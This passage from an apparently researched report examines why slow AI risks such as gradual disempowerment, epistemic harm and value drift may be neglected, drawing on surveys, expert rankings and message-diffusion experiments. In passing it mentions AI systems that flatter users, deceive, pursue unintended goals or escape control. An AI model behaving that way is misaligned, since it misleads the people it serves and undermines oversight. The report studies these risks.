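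Real conversations gave a less clear result. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains about 838,000 conversations between some 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine, although other measures gave unclear results for one of them. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two effects were statistically significant.

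Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have been better at certain tasks and attracted more requests for them. People's questions to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since a user could ask a narrower range of questions without changing their opinions.

### When the harm affects the people who would detect it

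Diffuse epistemic harm is unusual because it may weaken people's ability to detect it. People find mistakes in their beliefs by reasoning, consulting sources and arguing with others, and this harm may weaken all three. Most hazards leave the means of detecting them intact. Radon damages lungs, for example, but it didn't stop the alarms at the Limerick power station from working. Kasirzadeh includes epistemic harm in her scenario as "epistemic insecurity", in which fakes become so good that people can't verify a document or even a message from a friend. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, argues that existing accounts assume a society still capable of thinking well enough to respond. If society loses that ability first, it won't heed warnings about other risks.

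Lead is a partial precedent, because it impaired children's intelligence and some of those children must have grown up to work in public health. Researchers still discovered the damage because they had intelligence tests, milk teeth that recorded past exposure, and other children with less lead in their bodies. A society can detect harm to its own judgement if it has a measure that the harm doesn't distort, records of past exposure, and a group that largely escaped the harm. Such a group could be hard to find once nearly everyone uses similar AI systems at school and work, because AI would have influenced most people's thinking, either directly or through their colleagues.

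Small losses in accuracy are hard for the people who suffer them to notice, but they are still detectable. While some people still make little use of AI, heavier users can compare results and argue with them. Researchers can also run experiments that randomly assign who gets an AI's help. The harm is most likely to go unnoticed when it affects nearly everyone and nobody took measurements beforehand.

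Value drift raises a further problem because it changes the standard by which people judge whether anything has gone wrong. People whose values have shifted will tend to approve of the result. The abolition of slavery also changed people's values, and hardly anyone now wants to reverse it, so people cannot use later approval to distinguish corruption from moral progress. Researchers can document that values have changed, and perhaps that AI contributed, but they cannot settle by measurement whether the change is a harm, because that judgment also depends on values.

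### Why society might fight back

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these theories leave out politics. Jedlička argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, losing influence makes it easier for people to lose more, and nobody seems to respond by getting angry, joining a union or voting for a party that promises to stop it.

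The critique starts from the premise that people respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could change how governments and companies develop it before the feared system exists. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before a technological singularity and even prevent it.

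Beliefs then lead to organised action. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the union demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Another source of resistance is what psychologists call reactance, in which people who think someone is taking away a freedom often try hard to get it back.

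Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stronger traditions of employment protection and market regulation than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles. These differences would affect detection as well as resistance, because other countries could compare themselves with one that adopted AI slowly.

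The history of the British monarchy supports much of this. Officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends the money, which is the kind of empty authority that Kulveit and colleagues fear for humanity. But the kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over the powers of the crown and was executed, and James II lost his throne. People can lose real power while their titles survive, but they may resist losing it.

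Kings, however, had a lot to lose, knew exactly who was taking it and could raise an army. A citizen whose vote or labour counts for slightly less each year has none of those advantages. The argument that slow AI risks will go unnoticed may therefore hold for everyone except organised workers and displaced politicians.

Jedlička also overstates the charge. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, and in one of her examples citizens resist surveillance and the state responds with more of it. She also raises the problem of detecting when corrective feedback is about to stop working. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt as well, but thought AI-assisted security forces could contain it. If they were wrong, it was because they underestimated resistance's chance of success, so the disagreement is about how strong the opposing forces are.

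The historical evidence doesn't settle how strong they are. Jedlička presents the analogies as aids to thinking and accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The examples also come from technologies that people fought over. Satellite navigation may have weakened many people's sense of direction without provoking any riots. Studying only famous revolts makes revolt look more common than it is, and studying only radon and lead does the same for neglected hazards.

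### Anger about AI and the harms it might miss

Even if Jedlička is right that society will react strongly to AI, that reaction would not necessarily extend to every harm. People who lose their jobs know that they have lost something, can usually name a company that took part, and can demand compensation. People have much less to organise around when they lose relative influence, and almost nothing when everyone's beliefs become slightly less accurate.

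A successful protest might make the slow problem harder to see. If displaced workers won a generous income from the state, most of their anger would probably subside. They would then depend on a government that no longer needed their labour, which is close to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A demand for protected jobs would do more to preserve human influence. For instance, rules that keep writers involved in making films also keep people involved in making culture, whether or not the union had that long-term aim.

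Leaded petrol is an encouraging example because some of the help came by accident, from rules against smog. But those rules helped because lead and smog both came from car exhaust. How much public anger about AI would help with its slow harms similarly depends on whether those harms share a cause with whatever made people angry. A general pause in AI development would slow almost all of these harms, but better protection against cyberattacks would do nothing about flattering chatbots or a gradual shift in values.

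People can also react against the wrong target if they misinterpret what happened. Jedlička points out that when companies lay people off, the real cause may matter less than whom the public holds responsible. People may also fail to blame AI for a loss it did cause. Reactance occurs only when people feel that a freedom is under threat, and a helpful assistant seldom makes them feel that way. Some users become attached to their AI companions, and Jedlička expects them to defend the technology.

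Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could proceed broadly as its theorists describe for a long time before unrest broke out, and that people may recognise some risks only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. Both sides therefore allow for a long quiet period, but they differ over what would end it and whether it would end in time. For now, the better-supported expectation is that people will argue loudly about AI in general but pay much less attention to the slow harms that have no obvious victims.

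### Experts who are not convinced

Whether a risk is neglected depends on how serious experts think it is, and experts disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a serious risk in its own right. Tom Davidson, who has written about the danger of AI-assisted coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the idea is chiefly a useful way of looking at two other risks. In the versions Davidson finds convincing, either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, or a small group of people ends up with power. Davidson thinks a version with moderately misaligned systems that don't seek power deserves some thought, but finds it less plausible than a coup or an AI that does seek power.

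This affects how much attention the risk is likely to get, as well as how large it is. If a few people end up in charge, campaigners will have identifiable people to oppose. Power concentration therefore belongs in a separate category from the case where everyone loses influence.

Kulveit thinks specialists have their own ways of avoiding the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes a shell game in which an expert on one part of society assumes that another part will solve the problem. An economist might rely on the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist relies on prosperous citizens to hold the state accountable. Kulveit also suggests that researchers at leading AI companies have little institutional reason to pursue the argument, because their employers' plans focus on technical dangers. If so, attenuation begins among the experts,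 as it did when the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for ethylene dibromide in food and water but not in the air.

Readers who commented on the essay offered simpler explanations. One had read the summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped. Another said that busy people quickly dismiss papers like this because they take a lot of effort to assess and are usually not worth it. Several wanted a detailed story of how the process would unfold. These are ordinary reasons for not accepting a theory, and treating every unpersuaded reader as evidence of avoidance makes the theory very hard to refute. But these reasons don't show that the theory is wrong. People who dismiss an argument because it would take too long to check have filtered out a signal without evaluating it.

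Gradual disempowerment, then, can be called neglected only by the standards of those who take it seriously. The claim of neglect is easier to defend for narrower harms that researchers can measure, including the losses of judgement in individual conversations that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects to gradual disempowerment.

### Predictions for seven AI risks

The six features from the histories of radon, leaded petrol and global warming give a rough forecast for AI. The ratings below are judgements about each risk as people usually describe it. "Attention" means attention relative to the estimates of experts who consider the risk serious.

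| Risk | No single event | Delayed harm | No identifiable culprit | Benefits enjoyed at once | Scattered or weak victims | Organised doubt | Predicted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Possible | Low |
| Diffuse epistemic harm | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Possible | Low |
| Value drift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Lowest |
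| Power concentration | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Likely | Mixed |
| AI cyberattacks | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Little | High |
| Chatbot-linked suicides | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Possible | High |
| AI system escaping control | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Likely | High |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many interacting parties, and notes that people may welcome the capable AI systems that trigger it. Gradual disempowerment therefore scores highly on both missing culprits and immediate benefits. With epistemic harm, people know which company made the chatbot, but almost nobody can trace a particular false belief to it. Cyberattackers often stay anonymous, but the public easily recognises that somebody has committed a crime. A suicide has an identifiable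 victim and a grieving family, and there may be a transcript for reporters to quote.

The forecast for the three slow risks is partly circular. People call them slow because they lack a single event and do their damage late, so the first two columns could hardly have come out differently. The other rows are a better test. Chatbot-linked suicides involve a popular product and a company with reason to dispute responsibility, two features that helped to protect leaded petrol. If these deaths still attract much attention, a visible event and an identifiable victim probably matter more than the rest of the list. Power concentration has culprits but may have no decisive moment, so the attention it gets should help to show which of the two matters more.

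The list also does not distinguish between concern, priority, personal behaviour and official response. Taken at face value, it predicts that the slow risks will be attenuated on all four. If surveys find that people worry as much about losing their influence or judgement as about cyberattacks, the prediction about concern is wrong, even if priority is low or regulation is weak. Jedlička's critique would have more support if people also organised against those losses specifically. Anger about jobs or electricity bills would be weaker evidence, because people could feel it without having noticed the slow risks.

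## What surveys show about which AI risks worry people

The forecast based on past hazards is that people will worry less about gradual disempowerment, diffuse epistemic harm and value drift than about cyberattacks or an AI system escaping control. Surveys can test this fairly well for concern and less well for priority. The forecast does badly on concern. When pollsters ask Americans about harm to human skills, relationships or knowledge, about half or more say they are worried, and on some questions the public is much more worried than the experts. Older research on how people judge hazards helps explain why.

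### Dread and the unknown

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, to rate how risky thirty activities and technologies were, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. They then described each risk on nine scales, such as whether people took it voluntarily, whether death came at once or years later, how well scientists understood it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

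The scales overlapped a good deal. If people thought a hazard was new, for instance, they also tended to think that science understood it poorly. Researchers in this tradition, which psychologists call psychometric, therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings which rise and fall together and replaces them with a few underlying factors. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described the two main factors from a larger study of 81 hazards:

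- **Dread** combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest.
- **Unknown** describes hazards that people cannot observe, that are new, that science understands poorly and that do their harm after a delay. Chemical technologies scored particularly high.

The League members put nuclear power first among the thirty items, while a group of professional risk assessors put it twentieth. Lay people thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year but worried about an exceptionally bad one, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the gap. The experts ranked X-rays higher than the League members did, at seventh rather than twenty-second. That fits Roger Kasperson's observation that people tend to underrate radiation from medical sources.

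The unknown factor complicates the forecast because it includes delayed and invisible harm. Those features helped people overlook the hazards of radon and leaded petrol, but in the psychometric ratings they are part of what makes genetic engineering or a new chemical seem sinister.

Delay and invisibility can stop people from noticing a hazard and still make it more worrying once they hear of it. Anyone who answers a survey question about a hazard learns that it exists, if they didn't know already, but families living above radon-bearing rock in 1980 had no such prompt. Dread also affects survey answers more than delay and invisibility do. In Slovic's account, people's ratings of a risk and their wish for strict regulation follow the dread factor closely, and follow the unknown factor, which includes delay and invisibility, much less. Microwave ovens, saccharin and fluoride in drinking water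 all scored high on the unknown factor and low on dread, and a chatbot that makes its users slightly worse at checking facts would probably score similarly.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. Its theorists describe people losing control, being unable to reverse the loss easily, and passing the consequences on to later generations, all of which are features of dread. In daily life, though, people would experience it as a helpful assistant that they chose to use. Survey questions are much closer to the theorists' description, so they may well elicit more concern than daily life does.

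The two factors come largely from average ratings, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric scales explain only about a fifth of the variation in individual answers. The scales help predict which of two hazards the public will find more frightening, but they are much less useful for predicting who will be frightened.

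### The public and the people who build AI

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions, and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at recent AI conferences. The table gives the share of each group who were "extremely" or "very" concerned about four possible harms.

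| Possible harm | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Risks like these don't show the usual pattern of attenuation, in which experts are worried and the public is not. The share of the public that is highly concerned about job loss is more than twice the share of experts. A majority of the public is also highly concerned about weaker human connection, even though that harm has no single event or identifiable victim. The public and experts are about equally concerned about inaccurate information, the item closest to diffuse epistemic harm.

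Experts on a technology may worry less than the public about its social effects because they know more, or just because they expect to benefit from it, so their calm does not show that the public exaggerates. The experts Pew surveyed work on AI, and 76 per cent of them expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Knowing how to build AI systems also does not make someone an expert on labour markets or friendship.

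The survey items also match the slow risks only loosely. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may not have considered whether governments will still listen to citizens whose work they no longer need.

A second Pew survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), came closer. It asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how AI would affect particular human abilities. On thinking creatively, 53 per cent thought it would make people worse and 16 per cent thought it would make them better. On forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50 per cent and 5 per cent. These harms are slow and scattered and come with immediate benefits, and about half of respondents expected them.

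Pew also asked the 57 per cent of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common type of answer, given by 27 per cent of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This is better evidence than people selecting an item written by a pollster, because respondents raised the harm themselves. But Pew asked only people who had just rated the risks as high, so those who gave this answer made up about 15 per cent of all adults.

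Brauner and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in Germany. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, they asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 brief scenarios of what AI might do in areas such as health care, art, employment and war. Participants judged how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall. The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more useful.

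So the experts expected AI to bring more change than the public did, but they minded it less. Risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgments, and only about a third as much in the experts'. This disagreement is partly about values, so better information might not resolve it. An earlier paper from the same project, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found no significant relationship between the public's judgment of a scenario and how likely they thought it was. Someone who strongly disapproves of a scenario may therefore not expect it to happen.

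### Faults that people can see

Most of these questions ask about harm in general terms. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University examined whether people recognise the faults that lead to harm. They surveyed 960 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant imagined using a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that opinions about real products such as ChatGPT would not affect the answers.

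The researchers wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate 12 ways generative AI can fail, drawing on reported incidents. In one, a person preparing a trivia quiz asks for African countries beginning with the letter K, and the AI omits Kenya. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked which type of failure each scenario showed, and the researchers moved two scenarios to a different category as a result.

Participants widely recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in decisions about how to design and release a system, including the improper collection and use of data. Participants thought of a wide range of possible harms when given a concrete situation, so a lack of imagination doesn't explain the difference. They had more trouble with causes they couldn't see on the screen.

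That is a warning about diffuse epistemic harm in particular. Anyone who knows of Kenya can easily notice when it is missing. A tendency to flatter millions of users, which begins in training, is harder to spot because any single flattering answer may just seem polite. People could sincerely tell Pew that AI will damage human thinking and still fail to recognise the damage when a chatbot agrees with them.

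Li and colleagues built their scenarios around incidents, which makes the survey questions more realistic but worse at asking about harms that are not incidents. They left out one known failure, the heavy use of resources by AI systems, because it doesn't tend to appear in a single exchange between a person and a chatbot. The same reasoning would exclude a slow loss of skill or a drift in values over a decade.

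Earlier studies that Li and colleagues review also suggest that people see AI's dangers as somewhat remote from themselves. Oppenlaender and colleagues found that people generally knew about the social risks of image generators, such as job losses, but were unaware of personal ones, such as legal trouble over copyright. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, apart from unhelpful answers and misinformation. Similarly, people in an area with high radon risk underestimated the danger in their own homes. Concern about AI's effects on people in general may do little to change how individuals behave.

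### How 272 specialists ranked 24 risks

AI researchers are a questionable baseline for judging social harm, so it is useful to also survey people who study AI's risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them, from 37 countries, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

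The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. They can reconsider without having to defer to a famous colleague or defend a position in public. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. The experts considered 24 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 74 earlier lists.

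For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and again assuming that both took "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. A rubric defined the levels for ten areas of harm, four of which appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harmful content | Democratic norms |
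|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most moderately offensive | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Misinformation reaching thousands | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation and unrest | Authoritarian takeover |
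| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use whichever gave the highest level. The severity score is then an average of the five levels, weighted by probability. In the worked example in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives a risk a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent of minor, 30 per cent of substantial, 15 per cent of severe and 5 per cent of catastrophic. The score is

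(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

Five risks ranked highest when experts assumed business as usual. The last column shows how many of the whole panel chose each risk when asked separately which three concerned them most.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions | Chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
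| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" means an AI system's own abilities, such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends to misuse them. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another at the expense of safety.

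The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. This figure is high partly because the definition of catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion as well as the death of a million people, although hardly anyone would consider the two equal. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because estimates of existing damage had passed it. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate records do, and that the most worried specialists may be the most likely to volunteer. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, but the order at the top is uncertain because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth.

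### Where the slow risks came

None of the 24 categories is called gradual disempowerment, diffuse epistemic harm or value drift, so the positions of these three risks depend on which categories one uses to represent them.

Three of the surveyed risks could count as diffuse epistemic harm. False information, which covers AI systems that mislead people without anyone intending it, ranked fifth for severity. "Loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts, was a top concern for 21.6 per cent of experts, the same share as dangerous capabilities. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns and twentieth for severity.

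The nearest match for gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this as people delegating key decisions to AI and perhaps ending up disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled". It was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns. Power centralization was among both, but it involves somebody gaining the power that others lose. Specialists worry more about a few people taking control than about everybody losing it, as Tom Davidson's criticism of gradual disempowerment would lead one to expect.

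No category covers value drift, in which people's own values change. The closest are misalignment, which concerns AI systems acting against human values, and the devaluation of human creativity, which mentions culture becoming more uniform. An expert who considered value drift the most important risk could have said so only in the comments.

The same panel ranked overreliance quite differently when rating severity and when choosing top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found risks outside their own field more salient, or that their concerns included something the severity rubric missed. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so at most 111 rated overreliance, while all 272 could choose it as a top concern. Experts who study overreliance may have found less reason to worry about it than outsiders see.

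The rubric is at least as good an explanation. Its ten areas of harm include property, privacy and the environment, but not the quality of people's judgement. An expert who believed that a billion people would become slightly worse at reasoning would have to express that harm as deaths, financial losses or failing democracies. If bad advice cost a billion users $100 each over five years, the $100 billion total would reach the threshold for catastrophe. But people asked to imagine a catastrophic financial loss are more likely to picture a market crash than a billion small mistakes. Saeri and colleagues also say that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, and that this could have distorted the ratings.

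The same problem was clearer with the welfare of AI systems. The rubric did not cover harm to an AI, and experts struggled to apply it. The researchers left the results out of their charts and warned that low ratings did not mean the risk was unimportant. That warning also applies to some extent to overreliance, though it was a less extreme case.

In one respect the scoring favours slow risks. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. The first would cost at most $100 million, and the second would cost at least $50 billion on average. The scale therefore gives steady, moderate harm much more weight than a calculation of expected losses would. Overreliance still came twentieth, so either the experts thought its harms fairly small or they couldn't match them to the rubric. The five-year limit also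 excludes most of what worries the theorists of gradual disempowerment, which would happen after 2030.

The ranks may also make the gap look larger than it is, because two risks can be twelve places apart even when their underlying scores are close. Each expert chose three of 24 risks, so picking at random would have given each risk an average of 12.5 per cent. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by just over 25 per cent, so the panel was far from agreement.

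These results make it hard to identify a single expert baseline for overreliance. By the experts' severity ratings, overreliance gets plenty of concern, perhaps too much, but by the same experts' list of top concerns, it belongs in the top third of AI risks. The choice of measure matters beyond this study because *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the severity ratings to judge what large companies say about AI.

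Job loss shows how much the choice of experts matters. Only a quarter of Pew's AI researchers were highly concerned about it. The risk specialists put the chance of catastrophe from the broader category of inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. The two groups answered different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But a critic could cite the first group to argue that the public exaggerates the danger, or the second to argue that society neglects it.

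The panel also rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Scattered victims recur in the histories of neglected hazards, but the panel found them for almost every AI risk, including those that get plenty of attention. This feature is therefore less useful for distinguishing between AI risks.

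### Concern without priority

Pew's respondents could say they were extremely concerned about every harm on the list, so we can infer little about their priorities from their answers.

More Americans worry about climate change than consider it a top political priority. In 2024 nearly two thirds told the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication that they were at least somewhat worried about global warming. In a Pew survey that January, only 36 per cent said dealing with climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, compared with 73 per cent for strengthening the economy.

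The gap appears to have been wider for AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering them a list. In 2025, roughly 1 per cent or fewer gave an answer that Gallup classed under computers and advancing technology, while half of Pew's respondents said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. AI has since become a much bigger political issue, so Gallup's share may have risen.

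Gallup's question probably understates the priority people give to AI's effects. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI may answer "unemployment", and someone disgusted by fake videos may complain about the media or the state of politics. With slow risks, people who experience the loss of influence as low wages or unresponsive politicians may demand action on those problems and never connect them with AI.

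In Pew's 2024 survey, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and far fewer worried that it would go too far. But these answers don't show which harms people want the rules to address. Someone who wants tougher rules because of deepfakes would give the same answer as someone who wants them because schoolchildren are forgetting how to write.

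Americans expect AI to damage creativity and relationships, and some raise these harms unprompted. The simplest version of the attenuation thesis, that experts worry about diffuse social harm and the public doesn't, is therefore wrong for the harms pollsters have asked about. The thesis holds up better when applied to how much priority people give these harms, where the evidence is thinner but points towards neglect. It also holds up better when applied to whether people recognise the causes of harm in particular cases.

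Poll answers also show little about how widely a worry would spread if the pollster had not raised it. Testing that requires experiments on what people read and pass on. The surveys also barely cover value drift. Even the specialists' list of 24 risks did not include it, so its absence from the results does not show that people have considered the risk and found it minor.

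## Experiments on how warnings about risk are received and passed on

Surveys present a risk to respondents directly, but in ordinary life people hear about it from a headline or a friend and then decide whether to mention it to anyone else. Experimenters have imitated parts of this process by passing messages down a line of people, drawing the same trend in different ways, and comparing warnings about AI. The results suggest that a warning about a slow AI risk would lose its details quickly, and would be more effective if it identified someone to blame or concerned people's children.

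### Ten retellings of a warning

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute, as their test case. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, then told the second person about it in an unscripted conversation. The second told the third, and so on.

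The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the second person, and three reached the last, all distorted. People also added seven pieces of their own, two of which reached the last person. The chains became less alike as the message was passed on. On average, 53 per cent of the content of one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 per cent.

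As a message passed along a chain, its tone lasted better than its facts. Positive and negative statements both became fewer, but the positive ones disappeared faster, so warnings made up a growing share of a shrinking message. The "amplification" in the paper's title refers to this growing share.

Speakers shaped the message to fit their own views. Those who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and those who were less worried tended to do the reverse, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved towards what they heard. Let *α*₀ be a listener's initial view of the risk, from 0 to 1, and let *σ* be the negative share of the statements that take a side. The listener's new view is

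*α* = *α*₀ + *s*(*σ* − *α*₀),

where *s* measures how easily people are influenced. The experiment put it at about 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 per cent negative therefore moves to 0.58, and passes on a gloomier version than they would have done before.

Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this process on a computer for up to 50 retellings and found that the message gradually took on the views of the group. A neutral message became alarming among worried people and reassuring among unworried ones. Even in a neutral group, chance alterations could make it alarming or reassuring.

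The simulation matched the real chains only when people started at an average of 0.65, so the participants already leaned towards worry about triclosan. The same mechanism would weaken a warning about a product that people like. It could strengthen warnings about AI among people who fear the technology and weaken them among those who use it happily.

### Nuclear energy and food additives

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread makes a message more likely to become more negative as people pass it on. Surveys identify dread as a sense that a risk is catastrophic and beyond one's control. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in and around two universities. Seven chains of people passed on written messages about nuclear energy, and seven passed on messages about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read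 four articles with a balance of good and bad points.

Over the whole experiment, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy that took a side were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster when people dread the topic. But when they compared the two trends directly, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.62). With seven chains per topic, they could easily have missed a real difference.

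Two other results suggest that dread matters less than one might think. At each step, people dropped similar shares of the statements about nuclear energy (37 per cent) and food additives (35 per cent). Participants were also more worried afterwards, by an average of 13 points out of 100, and the increase was about the same for both topics.

Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person received only the fifth person's message and another also read the original, balanced articles. Reading the articles reduced the share of distorted statements from 61 to 20 per cent, but did not significantly reduce the share of negative ones. For studying neglect, it would be more useful to reintroduce a full warning into a conversation that had become complacent, but none of these experiments did that.

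A message with no dreaded image would therefore not necessarily fade. The food additive chains stayed about two-thirds negative without an image like Chernobyl. But some of the articles on additives discussed cancer, which is much easier to picture than a loss of influence.

Complexity may hinder a warning more than the lack of an image does. The argument for gradual disempowerment has four steps, and a listener needs all of them to understand why it would happen. In the triclosan chains, after the first two positions, a piece of information had about a 20 per cent chance of disappearing at each retelling. If the four steps disappeared independently at that rate, all of them would have a 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, chance of surviving three retellings. A warning consisting of a single claim would have a 51 per cent chance. The 7 per cent figure is probably too low, because each step of an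 argument leads to the next, which may make it easier to remember than a list of facts. But after a few conversations, the warning could easily have become "AI is bad for us", which adds to general unease about AI but leaves out what people stand to lose.

### When people can choose to say nothing

People in the chains had to pass something on, so the experiments left out one of the main ways a risk loses attention in ordinary life, which is that a listener changes the subject.

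In the network games in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could choose to send their neighbours a "safe" or "danger" signal when a disaster might be about to strike, and an informed player could give an accurate alert. Players were more likely to send safe signals than danger signals, and safe signals spread significantly faster. A signal's accuracy made no meaningful difference to its speed, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings.

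Experience seems to help true warnings spread. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a similar game played over several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that. The games concern a sudden disaster, so they are a loose guide to slow harm. They probably give too optimistic a picture of slow risks, because a society that loses its influence over decades cannot go through the loss again and apply what it learned.

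### A lake that stops freezing

Moore and colleagues found that people on Twitter stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after about five years. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different kind of graph could make slow warming more noticeable. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over several decades, while others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs reflected equivalent trends, but the first used continuous data and the second used yes-or-no outcomes.

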